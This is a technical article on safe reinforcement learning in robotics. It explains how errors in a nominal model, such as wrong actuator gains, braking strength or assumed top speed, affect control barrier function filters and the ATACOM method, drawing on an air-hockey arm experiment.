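# Nominal model accuracy and the trade-off between performance and safety in safe reinforcement learning

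## Nominal models and the measures of performance and safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each time step the agent receives the current state, which for a robot usually means the positions and speeds of its joints and of nearby objects. The agent then picks an action, such as a speed command for each joint. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step for the task. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy to earn more reward over an episode, which is one whole attempt at the task.

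The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Most methods discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

$$\text{return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints on what an agent may do, such as requiring a robot arm not to strike a table or a drone to stay between walls. These constraints are hard to satisfy by trial and error, because an agent has no experience of the effects of actions it has never tried. Many methods therefore use predictions to rule out dangerous actions before the robot performs them. The predictions come from a nominal model, which is an assumed and always somewhat inaccurate description of how the robot and its surroundings move.

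### The nominal model and its errors

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of work from both control theory and reinforcement learning, write the true dynamics as a sum of two parts:

$$x_{k+1} = \bar f(x_k, u_k) + \hat f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

In this equation, $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action and $w_k$ is random noise. The first part, $\bar f$, is the nominal model, which is what the designer knows or assumes beforehand. The second part, $\hat f$, is the model mismatch, which is everything the nominal model leaves out or gets wrong. A nominal model consists of equations and their parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients, motor strengths and top speeds.

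The simplest mismatch is a wrong parameter. Suppose a cart on a rail has a true top speed of 1 metre per second, but the designer has entered 1.2. At 50 decisions per second and full throttle, the model predicts a move of 24 millimetres per step, while the cart moves 20. The 4-millimetre error has the same sign at every step, so after half a second the predicted and true positions are 10 centimetres apart.

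If a model's equations lack a term for some effect, no choice of parameter values will correct them. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) gives the battery as an example. Motor torque scales with battery voltage, which drops under load and varies with temperature and age. Simulators rarely include these effects. A torque limit that is correct for a battery at rest is then too high when the robot accelerates hard and needs the most torque.

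An outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind or debris under a wheel, comes from neither the equations nor the parameters. If a disturbance moves the cart by 4 millimetres per step in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the typical drift after half a second is 2 centimetres instead of 10. (Real disturbances are often less obliging. A steady wind pushes the same way for minutes.)

The distinction matters in practice because the repairs differ. In *Physical AI* (2026), calibrating the interface fixes a delayed command, while an unmodelled deformation calls for a better model. Mathematical treatments often drop the distinction. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) combine mismatch and disturbances into one error term $\epsilon$ and assume only that its size stays below some bound $\omega$. This is enough to prove that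 violations stay bounded, but it discards the direction of the error. Setting a robot's top speed 20% too high or 20% too low in the model can produce errors of equal size, but the first leads the robot to plan movements it cannot make, while the second leaves some of its speed unused.

Accuracy and caution are therefore separate properties of a model. A model that underestimates top speed is inaccurate but, in many tasks, cautious. A designer can also keep the best available estimate and add caution by allowing for a range of errors around it. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes the tension in choosing that range, which should be as tight as possible to leave the system free to learn, yet wide enough to contain the unknown dynamics. When a robot becomes safer or slower after its model is changed, it takes some care to tell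 whether accuracy or caution was responsible.

### Where the model enters

Safe reinforcement learning can use a nominal model in the training simulator, the safety filter or the planner, and an error in the model has different effects in each.

In a simulator, the nominal model stands in for the whole world. The policy never meets the real robot during training, so it adapts to the simulator's errors along with everything else. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation simply by exploiting such errors. They separate the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the performance gap, which is the difference in expected return $J$ for one given policy $\pi$:

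$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

Model error and the performance gap need not increase together. A policy that tolerates variation can transfer well from a crude simulator, while one that depends on precise contact can fail after a small error. Liu and colleagues saw such a failure with a robot arm that plays air hockey. Their policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but 12% on the real robot. The arm could still hit the puck fast, but small deviations in its tracking and in the puck's motion spoiled the precise direction needed to score. The performance gap measures only return, so a policy could keep its return on the real robot and still break far more constraints there than in simulation.

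A safety filter sits between the policy and the robot. It changes the proposed action (the action the policy outputs) if a prediction shows that the action would break a constraint. ATACOM, the method of Liu and colleagues, has a similar place, but it maps every policy action to a motion along the set of safe states, which it computes from the nominal model. This model can be much smaller than a simulator. For example, to keep an arm off a table, the model must describe how the arm responds to commands, but not how a puck slides.

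A planner looks further ahead, usually through model predictive control. At every time step, the controller searches for the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of future steps, executes only the first action, and then searches again from the newly measured state. Replanning limits the effect of model mismatch because each plan starts from the robot's actual state, but errors still build up within a plan, as they did for the cart.

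One robot can have several nominal models with different parameter values, so "the model was 20% off" means little unless one knows which model. In a separate experiment run entirely in simulation, for example, Liu and colleagues changed the top speed in ATACOM's model and left the simulator unchanged as the truth.

### Constraints at every step and budgets on average

Researchers mean at least two things by a safe policy. Under the stricter meaning, the constraint must hold at every step:

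$$k_i(s_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for every constraint } i \text{ and every step } t$$

For a robot arm above a table, $k_i$ could be the arm's minimum permitted height minus its actual height, which is positive only when the arm is too low. Liu and colleagues apply the condition to every episode of every policy the agent tries during training, including the poor early ones.

The looser meaning allows a budget. The environment charges a cost $c_t$ at each step, commonly 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and the agent maximises return while the expected total cost stays under a limit $d$:

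$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

This is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and called the CMDP the de facto standard for constrained reinforcement learning. A person chooses the limit $d$. Liu and colleagues also use the name CMDP for their problem, although its constraints apply at every step.

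Policies can meet the same budget on average cost and still behave very differently. Suppose that episodes last 1,000 steps and the budget is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A policy that takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode meets this budget exactly, and so does one that takes no unsafe steps in 39 episodes out of 40 and is unsafe throughout the other one. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint limits the expected cost and does not guarantee that each realised trajectory stays under $d$. The paper's high-probability theorem does not guarantee this either. It shows that, with high probability over the learning process, every policy the method selects meets the budget on average.

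Constraints on probability fall between the two meanings, and they also come in two strengths. Brunke and colleagues define one that must hold with probability $p$ at each step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes one that requires the robot to stay in the safe set for the entire horizon with probability at least $1-\delta$. The difference is large over long episodes. If steps were independent, a robot that is safe with probability 99.9% at each step would complete 1,000 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time.

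The type of constraint affects how much a method depends on the nominal model. To hold a constraint at every step, a method must usually predict the effect of an action before the robot takes it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) accordingly lists accurate models and a tolerance for conservative behaviour among the requirements of hard safety. A CMDP method can instead observe the costs that the agent incurs and adjust the policy afterwards, so it needs no explicit model, but the agent often breaks the constraint while it learns. Many researchers avoid these violations on the real robot by training in a simulator, which makes them depend on a nominal model again.

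### Return, success rate and violation rate

Experiments in this field mostly report three quantities. Return measures the policy's performance under the reward function. Success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task. Violation rate is the share of episodes, or sometimes of steps, in which the robot breaks a constraint.

Return and success rate can diverge because reward functions usually reward more than task completion. The air hockey reward of Liu and colleagues has separate terms for bringing the arm near the puck, making the puck move fast and ending with the puck close to the goal, so a hard shot that misses still earns some reward. Success rate has a different weakness, since it depends on a test that someone has to write. *Physical AI* mentions a simulated insertion task whose test counts an insertion as successful if the part reaches the right depth,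 even if the part would not hold in a real fixture.

The violation rate depends heavily on whether it is measured by episode or by step. In the budget example, the first policy has a violation rate of 100% by episode and the second has a rate of 2.5%, but both have a rate of 2.5% by step.

It also matters when violations are counted. Violations during training come from a long series of policies, many of them bad, and from random exploration, while violations after training come only from the final policy. If training happens on a real robot, the violations during training are actual collisions, which a harmless final policy does not undo. If it happens in a simulator, those collisions do no damage, and only the violations after training matter. Ray and colleagues argued for measuring safety over all of the agent's actual experience, in addition to the performance of the final policy. Their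 measure is the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. They concede that it has flaws, since a very long run can have a low cost rate despite a very unsafe start.

Their own results show how much the two figures can differ. They tested PPO-Lagrangian, a method that raises the penalty for unsafe steps whenever the agent exceeds its budget, on 18 simulated navigation tasks. By the end of training, its policies exceeded the budget by 2.6% of the amount by which an unconstrained agent's policies did. Its cost rate over all of training was 24.5% of the unconstrained agent's. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the second includes cost that the budget allows, but the first alone would give too favorable a picture of safety during training.

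Some papers combine measurements from during and after training in one figure. In their experiment on the assumed top speed, Liu and colleagues measure return and success rate over 1,000 episodes after training but count violations throughout training. These numbers describe different policies, so they do not show how often the finished policy breaks a constraint.

### A speed limit and an assumed speed

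One of speed's two roles in this literature is as a safety constraint. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, introduced benchmark tasks, some of which reward simulated walking robots for moving fast but charge a cost when they exceed a speed limit. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) sets that limit at half the top speed an ordinary agent reaches after ten million training steps, and charges a cost of 1 whenever the robot exceeds it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, gave the simulated "ant", a four-legged robot, a cost budget of 465 per episode. Their method met the budget with an average cost of 448. At a cost of 1 per step, this means the agent exceeded the speed limit on about 448 steps per episode, on average, while still satisfying the constraint.

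In the other role, speed is a parameter of the nominal model that gives the designer's estimate of how fast the robot or an obstacle can move. This estimate is not a limit that must be obeyed, but it can be right or wrong. Model mismatch concerns only this speed.

An underestimated top speed is easy to confuse with a low speed limit because the robot moves slowly in both cases, but raising the two values has different effects. For a robot that can move at 1 metre per second, raising the speed limit from 0.5 to 0.75 metres per second means the robot may travel faster, and predictions about it remain as accurate as before. Raising the assumed top speed from 1 to 1.5 metres per second changes neither the rules nor the robot, but the calculations of a safety filter with that model will include a retreat at 1.5 metres per second, which the motors cannot deliver.

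## How the nominal model turns a proposed action into a safe one

The control barrier function (CBF) filter and ATACOM both turn the policy's proposed action into one that is safe if the nominal model is correct. The harm from a wrong parameter depends on where it enters this calculation.

Both methods assume control-affine dynamics:

$$\dot s = f(s) + G(s)\,u$$

Here $\dot s$ is the rate of change of the state $s$, and $u$ is the action. The drift $f$ is how the state changes when the action is zero, such as falling under gravity or continuing to roll. The matrix $G$ gives the effect of each part of the action, so doubling the action doubles its effect. Friction and gravity usually appear in $f$, and motor strengths in $G$. For an arm that follows speed commands exactly, $f$ is zero and $G$ passes the command through unchanged. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Safe Robot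 Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* that such a simple model is enough for most tasks that people now give to large pretrained robot policies.

### The control barrier function filter

A barrier function $h(s)$ is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. For a robot near a wall, $h$ can be the distance to the wall. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\nabla h^\top f(s) + \nabla h^\top G(s)\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(s)$$

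The left side is the predicted rate of change of $h$, the sum of a part due to the drift and a part due to the action. The gradient $\nabla h$ describes how $h$ changes with the state. The designer chooses the positive number $\alpha$ (or, more generally, an increasing function of $h$). With $\alpha = 2$ per second, a robot 1 metre from the wall may approach at up to 2 metres per second, a robot 10 centimetres away may approach at up to 0.2, and a robot at the wall may not approach at all. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) adopted this form in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* because earlier conditions did not let $h$ decrease anywhere, so a robot in the middle of a room could not move towards the nearest wall.

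The filter then looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

$$\min_u \;\|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition and } u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max}$$

This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and constraints that are linear in $u$. Computers solve small ones quickly. According to Ames and colleagues, controllers of this type have run 200 to 1,000 times per second on walking robots and model cars.

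With a single constraint and no limits on the action, the solution is a formula. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters*, use it to study what happens when a filter intervenes. Let $b = G^\top \nabla h$ be the effect of the action on the barrier, and let $q = \nabla h^\top (f + G u_{\text{prop}}) + \alpha h$ be the amount by which the proposed action satisfies the condition. Then

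$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{prop}} & \text{if } q \ge 0 \\[2pt] u_{\text{prop}} - \dfrac{q}{\|b\|^2}\, b & \text{if } q < 0 \end{cases}$$

If the proposed action meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds a correction in the direction that raises $h$ most efficiently, just large enough to meet the condition.

The designer's parameters can enter this calculation in four places. Errors in $f$ distort the prediction of what happens without action. Errors in $G$ distort both the predicted effect of the proposed action and the size of the push. If the model assumes a motor is twice as strong as it is, the filter issues only half the command needed to cancel a given drift. The limits $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are also assumptions about the robot, and the barrier $h$ may contain a parameter such as braking strength. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee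 Safety under Uncertainty* (2023) calls an error in $f$ additive and an error in $G$ multiplicative, because the effect of an error in $G$ grows with the action.

Real controllers choose an action, hold it for a short time and then choose again. For them, the condition takes a discrete form:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of its value that the barrier may lose in one step. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a robot that follows speed commands exactly, a rate $\alpha$ in one form corresponds to $\eta = \alpha\,\Delta t$ in the other, where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, apart from an error that shrinks faster than $\Delta t$ as the steps get shorter. At 100 decisions per second, $\alpha = 2$ corresponds to $\eta = 0.02$.

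### ATACOM

ATACOM uses the same $f$ and $G$ but solves no optimisation problem. Liu and colleagues start from a constraint $k(s) \le 0$ and turn it into an equation by adding a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$:

$$k(s) + \mu = 0$$

The slack $\mu$ is the room left before the boundary, so a robot 0.3 metres from a wall has $\mu = 0.3$. All the pairs $(s,\mu)$ that satisfy the equation form the constraint manifold. For a robot on a rail, the manifold is a straight line in a plane whose axes are the robot's position and the slack. The robot is safe if its pair stays on this line, which means that moving 1 centimetre closer to the wall must reduce the slack by 1 centimetre. The directions of movement that obey this rule make up the tangent space.

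ATACOM keeps the robot from using up all its slack at once by giving the slack artificial dynamics, $\dot\mu = \sigma(\mu)\,u_\mu$. The virtual action $u_\mu$ exists only inside the controller. Because $\sigma$ is an increasing function with $\sigma(0) = 0$, the slack can change only more slowly as it runs out. Liu and colleagues prove that the slack never reaches zero in finite time, so in continuous time, with an exact model, the robot never reaches the wall.

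For one constraint, staying on the manifold requires

$$\psi + J_k G\, u_s + \sigma(\mu)\,u_\mu = 0, \qquad \psi = J_k f$$

where $u_s$ is the action that the robot will perform, $J_k$ describes how $k$ changes with the state, and $\psi$ is the speed at which the drift alone carries the robot towards the boundary. The controller is

$$\begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = \underbrace{-J_u^\dagger\,\psi}_{\text{drift compensation}} \;\underbrace{-\,\lambda J_u^\dagger\,(k+\mu)}_{\text{contraction}} \;+\; \underbrace{B_u\,u}_{\text{tangential}}, \qquad J_u = \begin{bmatrix} J_k G & \sigma(\mu)\end{bmatrix}$$

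The pseudo-inverse $J_u^\dagger$ gives the smallest combination of real and virtual action that produces a required change.

The drift-compensation term cancels the drift $\psi$. Far from the boundary, the slack absorbs nearly all of the drift, but at the boundary $\sigma$ is zero, so the motors have to cancel all of it. In practice, Liu and colleagues compensate only for drift towards the boundary, since drift away from it is harmless.

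The contraction term is zero while the robot is safe. After a violation, it pulls the robot back toward safety at a rate set by $\lambda$, and it keeps violations bounded when disturbances are bounded.

The tangential term multiplies the policy's action $u$ by the matrix $B_u$. The columns of $B_u$ lie in the tangent space of the manifold, so $J_u B_u = 0$ and any action the policy outputs becomes motion along the manifold.

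For the robot on a rail with $G = 1$ and no drift, a command of size 1 towards the wall becomes a real speed of

$$\frac{\sigma(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\sigma(\mu)^2}}$$

One choice Liu and colleagues use is $\sigma(\mu) = e^{\beta\mu} - 1$. With $\beta = 1$, the robot moves at 86% of the commanded speed when the slack is 1, at 10% when it is 0.1 and at 1% when it is 0.01. With $\beta = 10$, it still moves at 86% when the slack is 0.1. The parameter $\beta$ therefore sets how cautious the controller is but does not affect the model's accuracy.

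Liu and colleagues tested values of $\beta$ from 0.3 to 10 on a simulated robot that had to drive around a round obstacle. The robot followed speed commands, so its model was essentially exact. It never hit the obstacle during training at any value of $\beta$, but larger values earned a higher return, and at the smallest, most cautious value the robot did not reach its target in time. With a correct model, extra caution reduced performance without preventing any collisions. However, a large $\beta$ requires a faster control loop because the manifold curves more sharply, so an action tangent to it at the start of a step moves the system off it by the end.

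An error in $f$ affects ATACOM through $\psi$, and an error in $G$ affects all three terms through $J_u$. If the motor's true gain is $g$ and its gain in the model is $\hat g$, the robot on the rail moves at $g\,\sigma/\sqrt{\hat g^2 + \sigma^2}$. Close to the wall, this speed is roughly $(g/\hat g)\,\sigma(\mu)$, so modeling the gain at half its true value doubles the speed of the final approach.

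The policy does not need to account for the safety layer. Tölle and colleagues placed ATACOM behind π0, a large pretrained policy that follows written instructions, and had a robot arm put fruit and balls into a box. With ATACOM, every run was safe, while π0 alone often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. The average time per task rose from 23 to 25 seconds, but on the easiest task it fell from 26 to 24 seconds, apparently because the arm no longer lost its alignment by bumping into the table.

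### How the two methods differ

Liu and colleagues show that CBF filters and ATACOM are closely related. With $h = -k = \mu$, the same terms appear in both, but the CBF condition is an inequality and the ATACOM condition is an equation. A CBF filter therefore does not change an action that moves the robot away from the wall. In ATACOM, the tangential term shrinks near the wall in both directions, so the robot leaves as slowly as it approached. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) fix this in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their version uses the model to predict whether an action brings the robot closer to the constraint, and reshapes the action only if it does. With a single motor, this test depends only on the sign of the gain, so a 30% error in the gain does not change the result. The amount of reshaping still depends on the gain's size,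 and they state their safety guarantee for a perfect model.

The methods also intervene at different times. ATACOM slows the robot gradually as it approaches a boundary, whereas the CBF filter does nothing until the proposed action would break the condition. Liu and colleagues compared them on a simulated quadrotor flying a figure of eight between walls, with random disturbances. ATACOM was safer and less affected by the disturbances, which they attribute to the gradual slowing. But a smaller $\alpha$ also makes a CBF filter intervene earlier, so one comparison at fixed settings is not enough to tell which method is better. ATACOM needed less computation, although this saved only about 7 minutes in a 5-hour training run.

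The difference is greatest when no action satisfies every constraint. Suppose one obstacle requires a robot on a rail to move right at 0.4 metres per second or faster, and another requires it to move left at 0.2 metres per second or faster. The quadratic program then has no solution, so the filter returns no action unless the designer has provided a fallback. ATACOM's pseudo-inverse returns the least-squares compromise, which is 0.1 metres per second to the right and misses each requirement by 0.3 metres per second.

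*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) keeps the quadratic program but lets it violate constraints, with a penalty proportional to the total shortfall. In the example, every speed between the two requirements has the same total shortfall of 0.6, so the program picks the one nearest to the proposed action. If the policy proposes going right, the robot moves right at 0.4, which meets one requirement and violates the other. Both compromises give the robot a definite action, but neither makes it safe.

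Actuator limits can produce the same situation with a single constraint. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that the program may have no solution when the safety condition demands more than the actuators can give, and they derive regions of states where this cannot happen for linear systems. Kushwaha and Biron measure the available room as actuation authority, the largest change in the barrier that the permitted actions can cause in one step:

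$$\text{authority} = \sum_i |b_i|\,\frac{u_{\max,i} - u_{\min,i}}{2}$$

The filter calculates $b$ from the nominal model, so a wrong gain can hide the problem. Suppose commands range from −1 to 1, the true gain is 1 and the assumed gain is 1.3. The filter then calculates that the robot can produce a change of up to 1.3, when it can produce only 1. If a situation requires a change of 1.2, the program returns a solution, but the robot can't deliver it.

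### A wrong actuator gain

Consider a robot at distance $h$ from a wall. A command $u$ moves it $g\,u$ closer in one step, but the filter assumes $\hat g\,u$. The policy proposes to drive at the wall as fast as possible, and the filter lets the distance shrink by a share $\eta$ per step. It therefore permits the command $u = \eta h/\hat g$, and the true next distance is

$$h_{\text{next}} = h - g\,\frac{\eta h}{\hat g} = h\left(1 - \eta\,\frac{g}{\hat g}\right)$$

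With $h = 1$, $\eta = 0.8$ and $g = 1$, the results are:

| Assumed gain $\hat g$ | Permitted command | Predicted next distance | True next distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.20 | −0.14 (collision) |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.3 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.38 (slow approach) |

The prediction is the same in every row, so the filter's own calculation does not show the error. Underestimating the gain leads to a collision because the filter permits a command whose effect is stronger than predicted. Overestimating it slows the robot, which needs five steps to cover 99% of the distance to the wall with $\hat g = 1.3$, compared with three with the correct gain.

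A collision in this example requires $\hat g < \eta g$, so the choice of $\eta$ matters as much as the error in $\hat g$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and the same wrong gain of 0.7, the robot is 0.29 from the wall after one step and 0.08 after two. Every step leaves 29% of the remaining distance, so the robot never hits the wall. With $\eta = 0.02$, a collision would require an assumed gain more than 50 times too small. The robot still approaches faster than the designer intended, but the filter measures the distance again before the robot has moved far. A cautious filter can thus be safe with a poor model, but it makes the approach slow.

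An overestimated gain can cause a collision if the obstacle moves. Suppose that, instead of the wall, there is an obstacle that moves 0.5 towards the robot in each step and starts 0.2 away, again with $\eta = 0.8$. The filter has to keep the next distance at 0.04 or more, so the robot must retreat by 0.34, and the filter sends the command $0.34/\hat g$. With the correct gain, the next distance is 0.04. With $\hat g = 0.7$, the robot retreats further than necessary and ends up 0.19 away. With $\hat g = 1.3$, it retreats by only 0.26, and the obstacle hits it. The same overestimate only slowed the robot at the wall, but here the robot has to move far enough to escape.

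Mousavi, Mestres and Ames prove a related result for linear systems in continuous time. They leave the proposed action unchanged and multiply only the filter's correction by a factor $\kappa$, which might be below 1 if the actuators are weak or the solver is imprecise. If $\kappa$ is 1 or more, the system stays in the safe set. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the system violates the barrier condition in every state where the filter intervenes. If the correction is too strong, the robot may stay safe but become unstable, for example by swinging back and forth instead of settling.

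A wrong gain also differs from an outside disturbance such as wind, because the error it causes grows with the command. Buch, Liao and Seiler (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties*, consider actuators that deliver somewhere between a lower and an upper multiple of the command. If the range is 70% to 130%, the error can be up to 30% of the command. It is zero when the robot does nothing and largest when the filter makes a strong correction. A fixed bound on disturbances is therefore too large for small commands and may be too small for strong corrections.

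Errors in gains can be far larger than 30%. Kushwaha and Biron fitted a model to data from a simulated quadrotor whose recorded actions varied little. The estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The last estimate has the wrong sign, so a filter using that model would speed the motor up when it should slow it down, and adjusting $\eta$ would not fix this.

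### Overestimated braking

Many robots and all cars control acceleration instead of speed. An acceleration command affects speed immediately but distance only later, so when $h$ is the distance, the action does not appear in the barrier condition and the filter has nothing to adjust. The usual remedy is a barrier that also depends on speed and an assumed braking strength.

Ames and colleagues built such a barrier to keep a car in its lane. The car's centre may be at most 0.9 metres from the middle of the lane, and its sideways acceleration may be at most $a_{\max}$, which they set at 0.3 times gravity. For a car at a distance $y$ from the middle that is drifting outwards at speed $\dot y$, the barrier is

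$$h = 0.9 - y - \frac{\dot y^2}{2\,a_{\max}}$$

The last term is the distance the car needs to stop its sideways motion. At 1 metre per second this is 17 centimetres, so the filter must be steering back at full strength by the time the car is 17 centimetres from the limit. If the road is slippery and the tyres provide only half the assumed acceleration, the car needs 34 centimetres and crosses the limit.

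The same formula gives the stopping distance of a robot that drives straight at a wall. At 2 metres per second, an assumed deceleration of 2 metres per second squared gives

$$\frac{v^2}{2\hat a} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 2} = 1.0 \text{ metre}$$

If the brakes actually deliver 1.6 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.25 metres to stop. A filter that permits full speed until the last metre lets the robot hit the wall at about 0.9 metres per second.

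Measuring again at every step does not help this time. A tenth of a second after braking begins, the robot is 0.81 metres from the wall and moving at 1.84 metres per second. Even under the wrong model, it now needs 0.85 metres to stop. The barrier is negative, but the robot is already braking as hard as it can, so the filter has no better action left. In the gain example, the filter could still send a smaller command after detecting an error.

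Underestimating the braking has the opposite effect. If the brakes deliver 2.5 m/s² but the model assumes 2, the robot stops after 0.8 metres and leaves 20 centimetres unused. Ames and colleagues deliberately assumed weaker braking in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen speed but at a safe distance from the car ahead. Their first filter had no force limit, and it kept the distance but braked and accelerated harder than passengers find comfortable. The second allowed at most a quarter of gravity in either direction and included that limit in the barrier. The car then kept a safe distance without exceeding the comfort limit, but it braked earlier and took longer to reach its chosen speed.

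### Which direction of error is dangerous

The examples fit one formula. Suppose that the model is right except that it contains a gain $\hat g$ where the true gain is $g$, and that the filter has intervened, so its prediction meets the barrier condition exactly. The true amount by which the robot meets the condition is then

$$\left(1 - \frac{g}{\hat g}\right)\left(\alpha h + \nabla h^\top f\right)$$

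and a negative value means that the robot breaks it. The second bracket is positive if the robot would satisfy the condition by doing nothing, as it would in front of a wall. The danger then comes from the robot's own movement, and an underestimated gain breaks the condition. The bracket is negative if doing nothing would break the condition, as with the approaching obstacle. The robot then needs its motors to get away, and an overestimated gain breaks the condition. In ATACOM the same ratio $g/\hat g$ has both effects near the boundary. An underestimated gain makes the tangential term too strong, while an overestimated gain makes the drift compensation too weak.

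Overestimating the robot's ability to avoid harm is therefore dangerous, and so is underestimating the effect of its own actions. Some parameters, such as the motor gain, affect both, so no constant error in them is safe in every situation. In these examples the robot brakes only to avoid harm, so an underestimate of braking strength is always on the safe side. Ames and colleagues use this when they leave air resistance out of the model they use to derive the cruise control's barrier. The omission makes the model less accurate, but air resistance helps a car brake, so the barrier remains valid when air resistance is present.

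If a robot depends on speed to stay safe, overestimating its top speed can be unsafe, just as overestimating its braking strength can be. Liu and colleagues found that when ATACOM is given too high a top speed, it sends commands that exceed the robot's real limit. The robot cuts them off at that limit, which leads to constraint violations.

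## An experiment that varied a robot's assumed maximum speed

In a 2025 study in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, Liu and colleagues observed this in a simulated game of air hockey. They gave ATACOM seven values for the arm's maximum joint speed, from 50% to 150% of the true value, and trained separate policies with each. The simulated arm stayed the same.

### The arm, the task and the training

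The robot is a KUKA iiwa 14, a seven-joint arm that holds an air hockey mallet. The puck starts at a random position, and the arm has to hit it into the opponent's goal. Fifty times per second, the policy receives 33 numbers describing the arm and the puck, and outputs a desired speed for each joint. ATACOM converts this output into a command that should respect the constraints. A tracking controller then adjusts the motor torques 1,000 times per second so the joints follow the command.

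The arm must satisfy 21 constraints. Fourteen keep the seven joints between their lowest and highest angles. Five keep the mallet at the height of the table and inside its edges, and two keep the elbow and wrist from hitting the table. None limits how fast a joint may turn. Instead, the tracking controller enforces the joints' maximum speed by cutting off any faster command.

The joints must coordinate closely to meet the height constraints. A single rotating joint moves the mallet along an arc, so the mallet can slide across a flat table only if several joints turn at matched speeds. If one turns too slowly, the mallet may lift off the table or press into it.

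Liu and colleagues trained the policies with soft actor-critic. This algorithm learns a policy and a value function, which estimates the return from each action, and it encourages some randomness so that the agent keeps exploring. They did five runs for each of the seven assumed speeds, or 35 in total. Each run lasted 3 million steps, which is about 17 hours of motion at 50 steps per second. The parameter $\beta$, which determines how early ATACOM slows the arm near a constraint, was 2 in every run.

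The reward has no penalty for breaking a constraint. The policy therefore gains nothing by avoiding violations, and ATACOM alone has to prevent them.

### Results for the seven assumed speeds

Return, puck speed and success rate all rose with the assumed maximum speed. Liu and colleagues explain that with a higher assumed maximum, the arm could hit the puck harder, so the puck reached the goal in fewer steps. Constraint violations were generally less frequent when the assumed speed was 50%, 80% or 90% of the true limit than when it was 110%, 120% or 150%. When the assumed speed equaled the true limit, the arm broke at least one constraint in 0.1% of training episodes.

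That 0.1% is the only result of the experiment given as a number in the paper's text. The others appear as box plots, each summarising five runs. The overall trend is more reliable than any difference between neighbouring settings, such as 90% and 100%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.1% mainly to the low control frequency and to tracking errors. Both are forms of model mismatch that persist at the 100% setting, which makes only the speed limit exact. ATACOM's nominal model assumes that the arm reaches any commanded speed instantly, whereas the simulated arm has mass and needs time to accelerate.

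If the joints turn at constant speeds between two control decisions, the mallet follows a slight arc, although the table is flat. At the robot's control frequency, a mallet moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 centimetres between decisions. On an arc with a radius of half a metre, it ends about 0.4 millimetres away from a straight line. The deviation grows with the square of the speed, so at 1.5 metres per second it is about 0.9 millimetres. Faster motion can therefore cause more violations even if the tracking controller never cuts off a command.

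### How truncation makes a safe command unsafe

Liu and colleagues say the key reason for the extra violations is truncation, the cutting off of commands at the arm's true limit. Truncation makes a command slower, but it can still be dangerous because it can also change the direction of the motion.

Consider an arm with two joints at angles $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the constraint

$$2q_1 + q_2 \le c$$

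When the arm is exactly at the boundary, it can stay there while moving only if $2\dot q_1 + \dot q_2 = 0$, so joint 2 must turn backwards twice as fast as joint 1 turns forwards. Each joint can turn at up to 1 radian per second, but the nominal model assumes a maximum of 1.5.

The policy asks for fast motion along the boundary, and ATACOM issues the command $(0.75, -1.5)$. This command is safe, because $2 \times 0.75 - 1.5 = 0$. Joint 1 can turn at 0.75, but joint 2 cannot turn at 1.5, so the tracking controller cuts its speed to 1. The arm executes $(0.75, -1)$, and the constraint value rises at

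$$2 \times 0.75 - 1 = 0.5 \text{ per second}$$

After one step of a fiftieth of a second, the arm is 0.01 past the boundary.

If the nominal model assumes a limit of 0.8 instead, the fastest safe command in the same direction is $(0.4, -0.8)$. Both joints can execute this command, so the tracking controller leaves it unchanged and the arm stays on the boundary.

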